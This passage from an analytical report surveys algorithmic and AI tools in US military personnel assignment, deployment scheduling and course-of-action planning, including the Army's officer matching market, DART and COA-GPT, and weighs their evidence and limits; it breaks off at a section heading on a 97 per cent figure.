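The first full cycle took place in late 2019. Kimmons (2020), in *More than half of officers receive top choice in first ATAP cycle*, reported that 95 per cent of more than 14,000 officers and 98 per cent of units submitted preferences. About 55 per cent of officers got their first choice, and about 67 per cent got one of their top three. In 47 per cent of assignments, the officer and the unit had ranked each other first. These figures combine markets that used the algorithm with markets where managers still matched officers by hand, so they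 do not measure the effect of the algorithm alone.

ATAP was still the Army's main way of assigning officers in March 2026, according to *From Participation to Domination* (Prueitt, 2026). Prueitt, a major who had recently managed officers' assignments, expected it to remain so for years. The Army has also been extending the market to other groups. *MILPER Number* (2026), an official message issued in June by U.S. Army Human Resources Command, sets up a market for full-time Army Reserve soldiers in IPPS-A, the Army's newer personnel system. The U.S. Army's *HRC Expands Retention Initiatives for Officers* says aviation warrant officers who move to new specialties will become available through the marketplace from fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

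The Army is also letting some officers avoid the market. In a scheme described in *2025 CGRIP a Success, Army Expands Program for 2026* (Sherwood, 2026), commanders choose promising lieutenants and guarantee them a return to the same division after their captains' course, in exchange for two more years of service. The scheme began with 35 lieutenants in five divisions and grew to 16 units and commands in 2026. One captain joined so that he and his wife could keep their house near Fort Drum. *Army Human Resources continuous transformation* (Nieves, 2026) reports that the Army plans more pilot programs to balance family stability against retention goals and moving costs.

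### What the field experiment found

*An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance* (Davis, Greenberg and Jones, 2023) reports a trial of the algorithm in the 2019 cycle. The Army divides its officers into separate markets by rank and occupation, such as infantry captains or logistics majors, and the trial covered 9,577 officers in 115 markets. The researchers worked with the Army to group these markets by rank and type of skill, then randomly assigned some markets in each group to deferred acceptance and the rest to the traditional method.

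In the traditional markets, managers placed officers who had special considerations, tried to honour mutual first choices and then matched everyone else as they saw fit. In the other markets, managers placed the special cases, ran the algorithm and then changed the assignments of roughly 5 to 10 per cent of officers. The researchers followed the officers for about two years in their new posts.

| Outcome | Traditional markets | Difference with deferred acceptance |
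|---|---|---|
| Officers who could have formed a mutually preferred match elsewhere | 9.6% | 3.2 points lower |
| Officers' average ranking of their new post, if they ranked it | 7.9 | 1.3 places better |
| Units' average ranking of their new officer, if they ranked them | 2.7 | 0.4 places better |
| Officers who said their list always reflected their true preferences | 24% | 2.4 points higher |
| Still in the Army after one year | 93.4% | 1.1 points higher |
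| Still in the Army after two years | 84.9% | No clear difference |
| Top rating in first-year evaluations | 48.3% | No clear difference |
| Promoted within two years | 29.6% | No clear difference |
| Changes by managers, per officer | 1.38 | 0.49 fewer |

The algorithm clearly made the matches more stable and saved managers work, with managers finishing 3.4 days sooner on average where 25 days is the norm. The other gains are less certain. Officers in the two groups reported about the same satisfaction with their new posts. The improvement in officers' rankings depends on which statistical test the researchers use, and the one-year gain in retention is no longer statistically significant once they correct for testing several measures of retention.

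The zero results are more informative than usual because the sample was so large. The first-year results rule out a rise of more than about one percentage point in the share of top ratings. But a unit can give its highest rating to only 49 per cent of officers, so this share would barely change if every officer did better, which makes it a poor measure of improvement across the whole Army.

The algorithm also had little opportunity to change the results. About 45 per cent of officers in both groups went to posts where the choice was mutual, and they would probably have got those posts under either method. In the markets assigned to deferred acceptance, the algorithm directly determined only about 28 per cent of matches. Some of those markets did not use it, and about 14 per cent of the traditional markets used it.

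Just over half of the managers were new to the job, and the benefits were larger in their markets. There, deferred acceptance raised one-year retention by 1.9 points and promotion by 2.9 points, and managers finished 6.5 days sooner. Under experienced managers it had no clear benefit for retention or promotion, and slightly more officers left before or soon after starting the new post. Davis and colleagues conclude that the algorithm can bring a new manager's results up to those of an experienced one. This is plausible, but it comes from splitting the sample, and managers were not randomly assigned to markets. After the trial, the Army adopted deferred acceptance for all its officer markets.

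### Private deals

An officer and a unit can guarantee a match by agreeing to rank each other first. This does no harm if each is the other's true first choice. But an officer who wants a post in Hawaii and fears not getting it may make this agreement with a unit in Kansas instead. The Army then records a mutual first choice, and its published success rate goes up.

Davis and colleagues use a small model to show why an officer can gain by misreporting preferences. Three officers all prefer post 1 to post 2 and post 2 to post 3. The units with posts 1 and 3 rank the officers at random, but the unit with post 2 favours anyone who ranks it first. Suppose the posts are worth 10, 7 and 1 to each officer. If all three are honest, each has an equal chance of every post, worth 6 on average. If one of them instead ranks post 2 first, that officer is certain to get it, worth 7. Honesty is no longer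 the best strategy, even though the algorithm is unchanged, because the unit's ranking now depends on the officer's.

To find out whether such deals were happening, the researchers looked at units that advertised several identical jobs, where an officer has no reason to prefer one listing to another. If officers had chosen among these listings at random, fewer than half of those who could have made a mutual first choice would have picked the listing where the unit had ranked them first. More than 90 per cent did, well above the highest rate in 10,000 simulations. The officers were fitting their lists to the units' lists, though some may have done so without any private conversation, by following the software's signal showing which listings had ranked them.

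In a survey after the 2019 market, 31 per cent of officers also admitted that their listed first choice was not their real one. In later surveys, 66 per cent in 2020 and 58 per cent in 2021 said they had altered their preferences to try to secure a mutual first choice. By 2021 the Army had made everyone agree not to ask the other side about its rankings, but the share of mutual first choices still rose.

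Misunderstanding explains some of this. In a 2020 article for the Modern War Institute, three Army economists urged officers to rank their dream job first even if the unit might rank them second, since the unit might not get its own first choice. They told units also to consider officers who had not ranked them first. But if a unit ignores this advice, an officer may still do better by making a deal.

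High first-choice rates have misled other institutions. Until 2006, Boston's schools made each round of admissions final, and many pupils got the school they had listed first. Davis and colleagues attribute this to families listing less popular schools first to be safe. To learn whether its market works, a personnel command should therefore ask officers anonymously, after they have received their orders, where the post ranked among their true preferences.

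### West Point's branches

The Army also uses matching to place new officers in branches, such as infantry or engineers. From 2006, cadets at the West Point military academy could get priority for a quarter of the places in each branch by offering to serve longer. Cadets ranked the branches and separately marked those for which they would accept the longer term.

An important omission in this form meant that cadets could owe extra service they had not needed to offer. Suppose three cadets want the last two places in a branch. The cadet ranked second offers extra years to be safe, and the cadet ranked third does not. The second cadet may now owe those years, even though they would have got a place anyway.

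As a remedy, Sönmez and Switzer proposed in 2013 that cadets rank combinations of branch and length of service. A cadet could put "infantry, normal term" first, "engineers, normal term" second and "infantry, longer term" third. The matching would use a relative of deferred acceptance called the cumulative offer mechanism, in which cadets propose these combinations in order and each branch chooses the best set from all the offers it has received so far. The Army kept its old system because it thought the longer lists were too complicated. In theory, the old system also gave the same results if cadets always cared more about the branch than about the length of service.

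A later change made the old system worse. Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2021), in *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design*, explain that for the class of 2020 the Army let branches sort cadets into high, medium and low tiers, and ranked cadets first by tier and then by academic, physical and military scores. Because it was in a hurry, the Army kept the old form and adapted the matching rules. Cadets were then made to owe extra service unnecessarily nearly four times as often. Offering to serve longer could also help a cadet win an ordinary place, which was not intended. Surveys suggested that cadets were losing trust in the process, and the Army brought in market designers.

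The Army used the cumulative offer mechanism for the class of 2021. Greenberg and colleagues stated the Army's aims as formal conditions and proved that only one combination of matching procedure and selection rule satisfies them all. Some cadets did not use the more detailed lists, but many valued having the option. The Army later adopted the system for university officer training, and the two routes together supply about 70 per cent of its new officers.

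The Army had to decide how much weight to give an offer of extra service relative to talent, because the mathematics did not determine it. In 2020, cadets who made the offer moved ahead only of others in the same tier. In 2021, medium-tier cadets who made it moved ahead of high-tier cadets who did not, and the Army raised the share of places open to such offers from 25 to 35 per cent. Both changes produced more years of service but matched the branches' preferences somewhat less closely. The U.S. Army's *Talent-Based Branching* says that the current process uses interviews and leadership evaluations as well as academic results.

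### Where the market fails

An algorithm that works from rankings needs long lists, but many participants submit short ones. In the trial, about 15 per cent of officers went to posts they had not ranked, and about 30 per cent of posts went to officers the unit had not ranked. The Army fills the gaps at random, by its own priorities as in the old system of central assignment, or by a mixture of the two. Officers in posts they had not ranked were more likely to leave, although they may have differed from the others in other ways.

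Lists are short partly because of the workload. Sherwood quotes the Army's distribution chief as saying that units might have to interview "hundreds and hundreds of officers" in six weeks for a hundred or more jobs. In 2024 the Army therefore tried a one-sided market for captains who had not yet held a key command or staff post, in which only the officers' preferences counted. This saves the units work. It also removes most of the reason for private deals, because a unit has no ranking to offer in return.

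When a market has more vacancies than officers, Army officials remove the surplus posts before running the algorithm, choosing which to leave empty by how short-staffed each unit already is. The remaining unpopular posts go to officers who could not get anything better, as post Z went to C. Deferred acceptance cannot make a remote base attractive, and a high average satisfaction rate can hide a small group of officers who fill most of the unpopular posts.

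Couples cause a deeper problem, because a stable matching may not exist. Suppose D and E are married. Their first choice is for D to take post P and E to take post Q at the same base. Otherwise, they will go together to another base that has room for them. Officer F prefers P to Q, and Q to anything else. P's unit ranks D above F, and Q's unit ranks F above E. If the couple take both posts, F and Q's unit would rather have each other. If F takes Q, the couple go elsewhere, leaving P empty, and F moves into it. The couple can then come back, because Q is vacant and P's unit prefers D to F, so the cycle repeats indefinitely. The Army avoids this by placing couples by hand before the algorithm runs, which is sensible but treats them differently from everyone else.

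Skills can affect the match only if people can find out about them. In the 2019 market, only 60 per cent of officers described their talents in their online profiles, according to the Modern War Institute. Those who did received 40 per cent more first-place rankings from units, though they may have been stronger candidates anyway. Many units posted little more than standard job descriptions. Five years later, Sherwood reported that officers and units could enter skills in the system but had no tool to match them. A unit that needs an Arabic speaker can still fail to find one who is in the market.

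Officers and units also learn to manipulate the system. Officers in 2019 kept changing their lists so that the software would signal their interest to one unit after another, until units no longer trusted the signals. The economists writing for the Modern War Institute suggested giving each officer a limited number of signals, separate from the list of preferences. More recently, Prueitt described units that break the rules by asking to see officers' past evaluations, and interviewers who oversell the job. Prueitt cites a 2024 study of more than 130 officers in which 46 per cent felt that units were not genuine. Units are not always to blame, since the Army sometimes changes or removes a post after officers have interviewed for it.

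### The case for central assignment

A stable matching protects each officer and unit from a match that both would rather leave, but it does not guarantee that the force as a whole gets the people it needs. The Army needs capable officers in Korea, for example, whether or not they want to go. In the trial, officers ranked posts in Europe more than 40 places above posts in the north-eastern United States, and in the markets using deferred acceptance they liked posts in Asia least.

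Units prefer officers with strong records, so popular units can get more than their share of them. Prueitt warns that this can also hurt the officers, because a unit with too many top performers cannot give them all the high ratings they need for promotion. A central manager can foresee this problem, but an officer and a unit ranking each other generally cannot.

Letting units choose can also bring their biases into the match. Davis and colleagues found that units in both groups were less likely to rank Black officers than white officers with similar recorded characteristics. Central managers have biases too, but a personnel command can check a few dozen managers more easily than hundreds of units.

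Minimum-cost assignment suits central control. A designer can require that every brigade gets some experienced officers, that married couples stay together and that the cost of moves stays under a limit, then minimise the officers' dissatisfaction within those constraints. But officials have to know what each post requires and what each officer can do, and the unused skills data suggest they often don't. Officers also have a reason to exaggerate their dislike of a post, as B did with Z, and those who feel badly treated can leave.

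People may become more willing to accept a market after using one. *A position assignment experiment among active duty United States Navy physicians* (Childers, Mingo and colleagues, 2025) reports that before a US Navy pilot, only 38 per cent of physicians surveyed preferred deferred acceptance. Afterwards, 79 per cent of participating physicians and 88 per cent of participating commands wanted to keep using it. The later survey covered only participants and asked a different question, so part of the increase may reflect who answered. It also measured opinion rather than how well the physicians did in their posts. Published trials from armed forces outside the United States are scarce.

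A force can combine the two methods by assigning its most important posts centrally and opening the rest to a market. The US Army does something similar when it places couples first. But as a force sets aside more posts, officers have fewer good ones to choose from and less reason to list their preferences honestly.

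## Scheduling the movement of troops and supplies

A fully staffed brigade is useful to a commander only once it arrives with its vehicles, ammunition and food. A large deployment sends thousands of loads through a few ports and airfields. Transport staff use software to check whether a deployment plan is feasible, and then to schedule each ship, aircraft and crew.

### What a deployment schedule contains

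The US forces keep a deployment schedule as a database. Each record covers one movement requirement, such as a unit, a batch of supplies or a group of individual travellers. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) lists the fields in a record. They include the number of passengers and the weight of cargo, with a separate figure for cargo that cannot go by air. They also give the dates, the means of transport and the route from the home base, through a port or airfield of departure and another of arrival, to the final destination. The schedule for a large operation can hold 40,000 requirements.

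Here is an invented record for a company of engineers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authorised strength | 120 people |
| Passengers | 150 |
| Cargo | 400 tons, including 60 tons of bridge sections that cannot go by air |
| Ready to leave home base | 3 May |
| Ready to load at departure airfield | 2 May |
| Transport | Air |
| Arrival at overseas airfield | 5 to 7 May |
| Required at destination | 8 May |

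Software can detect some mistakes in a plan for moving a company, such as listing more passengers than the company has members, having it reach the departure airfield before it leaves home, or sending bridge sections by air when they do not fit in an aircraft. DART, the American planning tool that Berliner and colleagues describe, had nearly 30 ready-made searches for errors like these. They found contradictions within a record, or between a record and the standard reference files. They would miss a cargo weight recorded as 400 tons when the true weight was 440, if nothing else in the data contradicted it.

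The staff then check whether the available transport can carry everything. For a quick check, they compare the tonnage due each day with the tonnage that the ships and aircraft can lift. For a more detailed one, they run a simulation, entering the number and type of ships and aircraft, the capacity of the ports, and whether the Suez and Panama canals are open. The program moves each load along its route and shows which loads would arrive late.

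### When an airfield is the limit

Suppose planners need to deliver 20,000 tons in ten days through an airfield with four parking places. Each aircraft carries 45 tons and occupies a place for three hours while crews unload and refuel it. Each place can therefore handle eight aircraft a day, so the airfield can handle 32 aircraft, or 1,440 tons, a day. Over ten days that comes to 14,400 tons, which is 5,600 tons short of the requirement.

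| Change | Aircraft a day | Tons in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 14,400 |
| Any number of extra aircraft | 32 | 14,400 |
| One more parking place | 40 | 18,000 |
| Two more parking places | 48 | 21,600 |
| Turnaround cut to two hours | 48 | 21,600 |

Extra aircraft would only lengthen the queue. Extra forklifts and fuel trucks might cut the turnaround to two hours and would probably cost less than two more parking places. The software has to represent ports and airfields as well as aircraft, because a planner who looked only at the size of the air fleet would miss these delays on the ground.

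The airfield will fall short of the 20,000 tons if the average turnaround exceeds about two hours and ten minutes, which is only slightly longer than the planned two hours. The calculation assumes that aircraft arrive evenly, day and night.

### The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started DART as a testbed for new planning software. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States began Operation Desert Shield, the build-up of its forces in Saudi Arabia. The developers worked intensively on DART that autumn to meet the needs of US Transportation Command. Both Transportation Command and US European Command used it over the winter.

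With the older systems, planners often waited days after running a simulation before they could change the plan in response. According to Berliner and colleagues, creating or modifying a schedule often took longer than the crisis it was for. DART let a planner find every record with a particular fault or feature, change them all with one command, run a simulation and see the results as graphs, all at one workstation. Berliner and colleagues put the new turnaround at minutes. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a history of DARPA's AI research, report that feasibility estimates that had taken four days routinely took hours with DART. The two figures probably cover different amounts of work. Berliner and colleagues worked for contractors on the project, so their account may favor the system, but a large gain in speed is easy to believe given how slow the older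 systems were.

People still wrote the plans. DART's developers intended it to expand a list of major units into a full schedule, but they had not integrated that function by December 1992. Planners chose the forces and their order, set the number of ships and aircraft, and decided what to do about late arrivals. The simulations ran on a copy of the schedule, so a planner could try a change without altering the original. DART's specification called for a staff to be able to analyse three courses of action within two hours. Berliner and colleagues thought the main limit on analysis was now the planner's ability to use the tools.

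### The claim that DART repaid 30 years of research

DART is famous largely for a claim about how much money it saved. The earliest version seems to be in the US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994), which stated that DART "reportedly more than offset" all the money that ARPA, as DARPA was then called, had put into AI research in 30 years. The passage gives no figure or source for the savings.

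A stronger version of the claim soon appeared in *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996), the preface to a collection of papers from the research programme behind DART. Tate cited the Commerce assessment but wrote that DART had paid back all US government investment in AI over 30 years. The assessment had referred to only one agency's spending and had qualified the claim with "reportedly".

A rough calculation shows how large the savings would have to be. Fikes and Garvey report that in 1983 DARPA committed $1 billion to a single ten-year programme to create machine intelligence. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* puts the cost of a typical airlift mission to the Gulf at $280,000. To save $1 billion on flights alone, DART would have had to eliminate about 3,600 missions, or one for every seven that the airlift flew by August 1991. Some savings could have come from ships or from not sending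 unneeded supplies, so the calculation does not refute the claim. But a saving that large should have appeared in the accounts, and neither the Commerce passage nor Tate cites any record of it.

It is also unclear how much of any saving came from AI research. Grosz and Davis (1994), in *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems*, credit AI research with major contributions to DART. But the main benefits that Berliner and colleagues list are modern workstations, a relational database, a graphical interface and software that connects easily to other systems. Businesses and universities already had most of these, and the military was slow to buy them. DART succeeded in speeding up planning, but the repayment claim is anecdotal.

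### Airlifts, tankers and ammunition

A feasible deployment still needs an aircraft, a crew and a time for every flight. During the Gulf War, Military Airlift Command scheduled these for an average of more than 100 missions a day. A typical mission took three days and visited seven or more airfields. At that rate, the command had about 300 missions under way at any moment and about 700 airfield stops to coordinate each day.

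The command worked with Oak Ridge National Laboratory to build the Airlift Deployment Analysis System (ADANS). Within three months, schedulers could use it to track loads and available aircraft, schedule missions so that as much as possible arrived on time, analyse the schedules and send them to command posts around the world. By 7 August 1991 the airlift had moved more than 966,000 passengers and 774,000 tons of cargo. These totals cover the whole airlift and don't measure how much ADANS added to it.

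Software also helped load the aircraft. A badly balanced aircraft is dangerous to fly, so planners must position each vehicle and crate to keep the centre of gravity within limits. The Commerce assessment reports that a program called AALPS, in which planners moved pictures of the cargo around a picture of the hold, cut the time to prepare and modify loads from about a week to about an hour.

Planning for tankers, the aircraft that refuel others in flight, can save fuel as well as time. Suppose a tanker can supply 100,000 pounds of fuel, and requests come in for five groups of aircraft that need 50,000, 40,000, 60,000, 30,000 and 20,000 pounds, in that order. A planner who fills tankers as the requests come in puts the first two groups on one tanker and the next two on another, and needs a third tanker for the last. A program that tries every combination will put the 60,000 and 40,000 pound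 requests on one tanker and the other three on a second, so two tankers are enough.

In 2017 the US Air Force replaced a whiteboard at its air operations centre in Qatar with tanker planning software called Jigsaw, and officials credited it with saving flights and fuel. Fuel use also depends on the pace of a war, so comparing fuel bills before and after would not prove that the software produced the savings. A better test is to plan the same day's refuelling requests with and without the software and compare the number of tankers in each plan.

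Much military scheduling is still done with spreadsheets and slides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) examines how the United States plans air operations, a process that takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first flights. Planners have to match targets, weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers, and often revise the plan several times before everything fits. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the kind of software delivery companies use is ideal for allocating aircraft across missions, but doubt that it could reliably choose the weapons or plan the tactics.

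Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also look at ammunition supply. US artillery units report their stocks and their expected needs for up to three days ahead, but the reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. An Army software team is working on a digital replacement. They propose connecting such reports to the Maven Smart System, which already holds the planned targets, so that a draft ammunition order is always ready for a commander to approve. In both cases they conclude that getting the data would be harder than writing the software.

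These are proposals, and the expected gains are projections based on Maven's record in targeting, where 20 people did work that had taken 2,000. Resupply may not gain as much, because faster planning does not increase the number of lorries available.

### How schedules fail

A plan can pass every check and still fail because its cargo data are wrong. If units report 20,000 tons of cargo but actually have 22,000, the invented airfield cannot deliver it all in ten days, even with two-hour turnarounds. Overestimating the average load per aircraft can also make a plan fail. The Gulf airlift carried about 31 tons of cargo per mission, partly because some aircraft carried mostly passengers. At that average, the airfield would deliver fewer than 15,000 tons. Berliner and colleagues foresaw that planners might need more accurate data once they could easily see it.

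Transport staff can check the load weights used in a schedule by weighing a random sample of loads before departure. Weighing only suspicious-looking loads would miss errors that seem plausible. Staff can then rerun the schedule with errors of the size they found to see which deliveries become late.

A schedule with accurate data can also fail because it has too little slack. Suppose the airfield achieves two-hour turnarounds and the staff fill all 48 slots, with an aircraft landing every half hour. One aircraft breaks down and blocks its parking place for six hours instead of two. Soon every arriving aircraft waits an hour to park, and the delay never clears because the schedule has no gaps. If an aircraft lands every 40 minutes instead, the other three places can handle all the traffic without delay. But 36 aircraft a day deliver only 16,200 tons in ten days. To keep this slack and still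 deliver 20,000 tons, the staff would need another airfield or a later deadline.

The two-tanker plan is just as brittle, since neither tanker has any spare fuel. In a real airlift, delays also spread, because an aircraft that leaves one airfield late may take another aircraft's slot at the next. A Gulf mission had seven or more stops where this could happen.

An optimiser tends to produce tight schedules because its objective function counts unused time and fuel as waste. Planners can test how well a schedule withstands disruption by simulating it thousands of times, with breakdowns and bad weather as frequent as in past operations, and counting the late deliveries. They should run a looser schedule through the same simulation, because it may well deliver more on time even though it looks less efficient.

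Experienced planners know some constraints that are not written down. A sergeant may know that the crane crew at a port does not work at night, or that a road floods in spring. Planners also know which of the written constraints can be relaxed. Fikes and Garvey describe the Barrel Allocator, a scheduler that the US Air Force later used to assign aircraft and crews to airlift missions. The missions usually needed more aircraft and crews than were available, so no schedule could satisfy every constraint. A planner who knew that a constraint was not critical could relax it, see the new schedule, and try again.

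Designers can find missing constraints by running the program on data from a past operation and asking people who worked on that operation what would have gone wrong with the program's schedule. Once the program is in use, planners can record a reason each time they change its output. If several planners move night arrivals at the same port because the crane crew is off duty, the designers should add the crew's hours to the program.

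Fast replanning brings a different problem. When a ship is delayed, a program may find that the best new schedule changes the departure dates of many units that have already packed. If it recalculates every few hours, those units may never have a stable date. The usual remedy is to make changes costly in the objective function. In this invented example, each unit with new orders counts as half a day of lateness:

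| Response to the delayed ship | Total days late | Units with new orders | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old schedule | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Minimise lateness only | 26 | 18 | 35 |
| Minimise lateness and changes | 27 | 2 | 28 |

The last schedule adds one day of lateness but avoids changing the orders of 16 units. Planners can also bar changes to any departure in the next few days. To test whether a program changes orders too often, they can feed it the updates from a past week in the order they arrived, then count how many times each unit would have received new orders.

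### Why scheduling suits machines

Smith, Frank and Jónsson (2000), in *Bridging the gap between planning and scheduling*, explain that AI researchers use "planning" and "scheduling" for different problems. In planning, each choice of action leads to further choices, and the actions interact in complex ways. Scheduling problems are much larger but involve little choice about what to do, and the difficulty is in choosing the order. Twenty aircraft can land in more than two billion billion different orders. A computer can search these far faster than a person can, and can check any schedule against its constraints in moments.

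The history of DARPA's programme fits this distinction. Tate put its budget at about $66 million over three phases. Fikes and Garvey write that its most directly deployable results were for scheduling, notably the Barrel Allocator. A later DARPA programme tried to automate more of air campaign planning. It produced promising demonstrations, but most of its results never reached users, apart from improved versions of the Barrel Allocator and one other tool. Fikes and Garvey blame the cost and risk of changing existing systems, so the difficulty of planning was not the only obstacle.

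Scheduling also depends on someone first setting the aims. With three-hour turnarounds, the invented airfield can deliver 14,400 of the 20,000 tons on time, so 5,600 tons must wait. A program can work out the effects of delaying ammunition, water or a field hospital, but it can choose between them only if someone has given it a numerical weight for the importance of each. The right weights depend on the commander's aims and on what the enemy does next.

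## Generating and comparing courses of action

A course of action sets out what the force will do, whereas a scheduling program starts from a list of things to move. Software can draft a course of action by breaking the mission into tasks with stored rules, by searching through possible allocations of units and weapons, or by prompting a large language model with doctrine and a description of the situation.

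### Stored rules

In the earlier example of a brigade that must seize a bridge by Friday, a rule-based planner uses a library of methods, written by people who know the doctrine, for breaking a large task into smaller ones. One method for seizing a bridge might be to suppress the defenders, cross, and hold the far bank. Another might be to send part of the force over a ford and attack from both sides, if vehicles can use the ford. The program picks a method whose conditions are met, then looks for methods for each smaller task. It stops when every task is something a single unit can do, such as a battery firing smoke at 04:55. If it reaches a task that no unit can do, it goes back and tries another method.

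*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean design study, describes rule-based systems as reliable and easy to interpret. A reviewer can trace each task back to the rule that produced it. But experts must write and update the rules, and the program cannot propose anything outside them. If nobody has written a method for crossing a river under constant surveillance by small drones, the program will plan the brigade's crossing without accounting for the drones.

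### Search

A search program starts from the available choices. If a brigade has six units, and each can take one of four routes at one of three times, there are nearly three million combinations. The program discards those that break a constraint, for example by putting two units on a narrow road at once, and scores the rest with an objective function.

Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, describe COA-Bench, a small test bed that represents each plan as a chain of actions with a score. The score is 0.5 times the plan's effectiveness, minus 0.3 times its cost and 0.2 times its risk. Here are two invented plans for the bridge, rated from 0 to 1 on each quality:

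| Plan | Effectiveness | Cost | Risk | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Ford | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The ford ranks first with the first set of weights, and the main road ranks first with the second. Staffs that compare plans by hand using weighted criteria have the same problem, although they know who chose the weights.

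The ratings usually come from an expert's estimate or a simulation, and they contain errors. A program that picks the highest of three million scores will tend to pick a plan whose rating overstates its effectiveness. The ratings also depend on the enemy's reply. In Vidra and colleagues' synthetic scenarios, plans looked weaker once the simulated enemy could choose the best of eight replies.

Reinforcement learning is a form of search in which a program plays many simulated battles and learns which choices win. One such program needed 112,000 battles to learn a single scenario. In *IFPV*, a 2026 study from Zhengzhou University in China, Huang, Hu and colleagues warn that what these programs learn often fails to carry over to new weapons or deployments.

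### Prompting a language model

A large language model can draft courses of action without training on the particular battle. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) demonstrated this at the US Army Research Laboratory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The prompt contained short extracts from doctrine on forms of attack and defence, the mission, the terrain, the position of every known unit, and the two commands the model could give. The model returned a named plan with a command for each friendly unit. A person could then ask for changes in plain English. The first draft took seconds, and a final plan took a few minutes.

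The prompt also required the model to explain why each plan was feasible within the time, space and resources available, acceptable in losses and risk, suitable for the mission, and distinguishable from the other plans. Human staffs apply the same tests, but here the same model wrote both the plans and the arguments for them.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which a task force had to cross a river and destroy the defenders. They generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. The best version, after two rounds of human feedback, scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert. However, the task force lost more units under the COA-GPT plans than under either the expert or the earlier AI programs. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, while the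 others could give new orders throughout the battle.

The scoring may have hidden how serious those losses were. A side gained ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge, and lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed. A plan could therefore trade units one for one without lowering its score. The enemy was also easy to plan against, since it held fixed positions at the crossings and flew one fixed patrol. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), a critique of COA-GPT, the Italian Army major Gallitelli warns against relying too much on such quantitative measures. Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later systems still use the same basic method.

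The method's main weakness is that a model can write a plausible plan without keeping track of distances, ammunition or time. Huang and colleagues list the typical results: conflicting actions, use of more resources than are available, and physically impossible manoeuvres. Adding more doctrine to the prompt will not fix this, because doctrine does not include how much fuel a particular battalion has left.

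### Combining the methods

Current designs therefore divide the work. Huang and colleagues used separate language-model agents to find routes, assess the situation and write the plan. A validator then checked the plan against hard constraints before it was carried out. In simulation, the system raised mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut operational cost by 41.7 per cent compared with asking a language model to write the whole plan in one step. This is good evidence for dividing the work and checking the result, but not for the system's value to a real staff, because the study only compared it with another program.

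Park and colleagues' design follows the steps of the staff process. A language model extracts the tasks and constraints from the higher headquarters' order. Simple rules define the area of operations, and other programs add layers for roads, rivers, high ground and weather. A generative model then uses enemy doctrine, the terrain and the units already sighted to estimate where unseen enemy units are. The system generates several courses of action, plays them against the enemy's most likely plan and recommends one, with reasons.

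On the enemy map, solid lines mark observed units and dashed lines mark units the model has inferred from the enemy's doctrine. If the enemy departs from that doctrine, every course of action will be built around units that are not there. A reviewer can delete or move the dashed units and see whether the recommendation changes.

Park and colleagues think that current AI can already generate all possible courses of action once it has good data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. They report no experiment to support this, and they list data, validation and robustness as unsolved problems. They also want a commander to keep making the final decision.

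### The US Air Force's three sprints

The best-known figures on machine planning come from three experiments the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, software teams had about two weeks to build tools with military operators and test them in simulated battles.

| | April | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something in the battle | Choose a weapon system for a target | Write courses of action |
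| Software teams | Four from industry, one military | Six from industry, one military | Six from industry, one military |
| Operators | US and Canadian | Air Force battle management crews | US, Canadian and British |
| People alone | Not published | 16 minutes, three options | About 19 minutes, 48% viable |
| Software | Three times as many valid solutions | Eight seconds, ten options | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

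The April task covered rescue and resupply as well as attack. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, explains that air battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. Their average decision time fell to one-seventh of its earlier level. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone, with a similar error rate. Because everyone used the new tools second, practice may account for part of the gain.

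The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that AI tools in the July sprint made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as human teams, and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, only 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, but officials calculated that changing one algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

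Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70 per cent are valid, 90 of the 300 are not, and the tool has not marked which. At 30 seconds each, an officer would need two and a half hours to check them all. A commander needs only a few good options, so the number generated is a poor measure of a tool's usefulness.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team running the sprints, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he described a tool proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He partly blamed the short preparation time, and expected that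 people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold speedup, whereas the battle managers using software in April were only seven times faster. The tasks differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the April figure includes a person making the decision, so it is probably the better guide to how much time a headquarters would save.

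### What the 97 per cent figure measures

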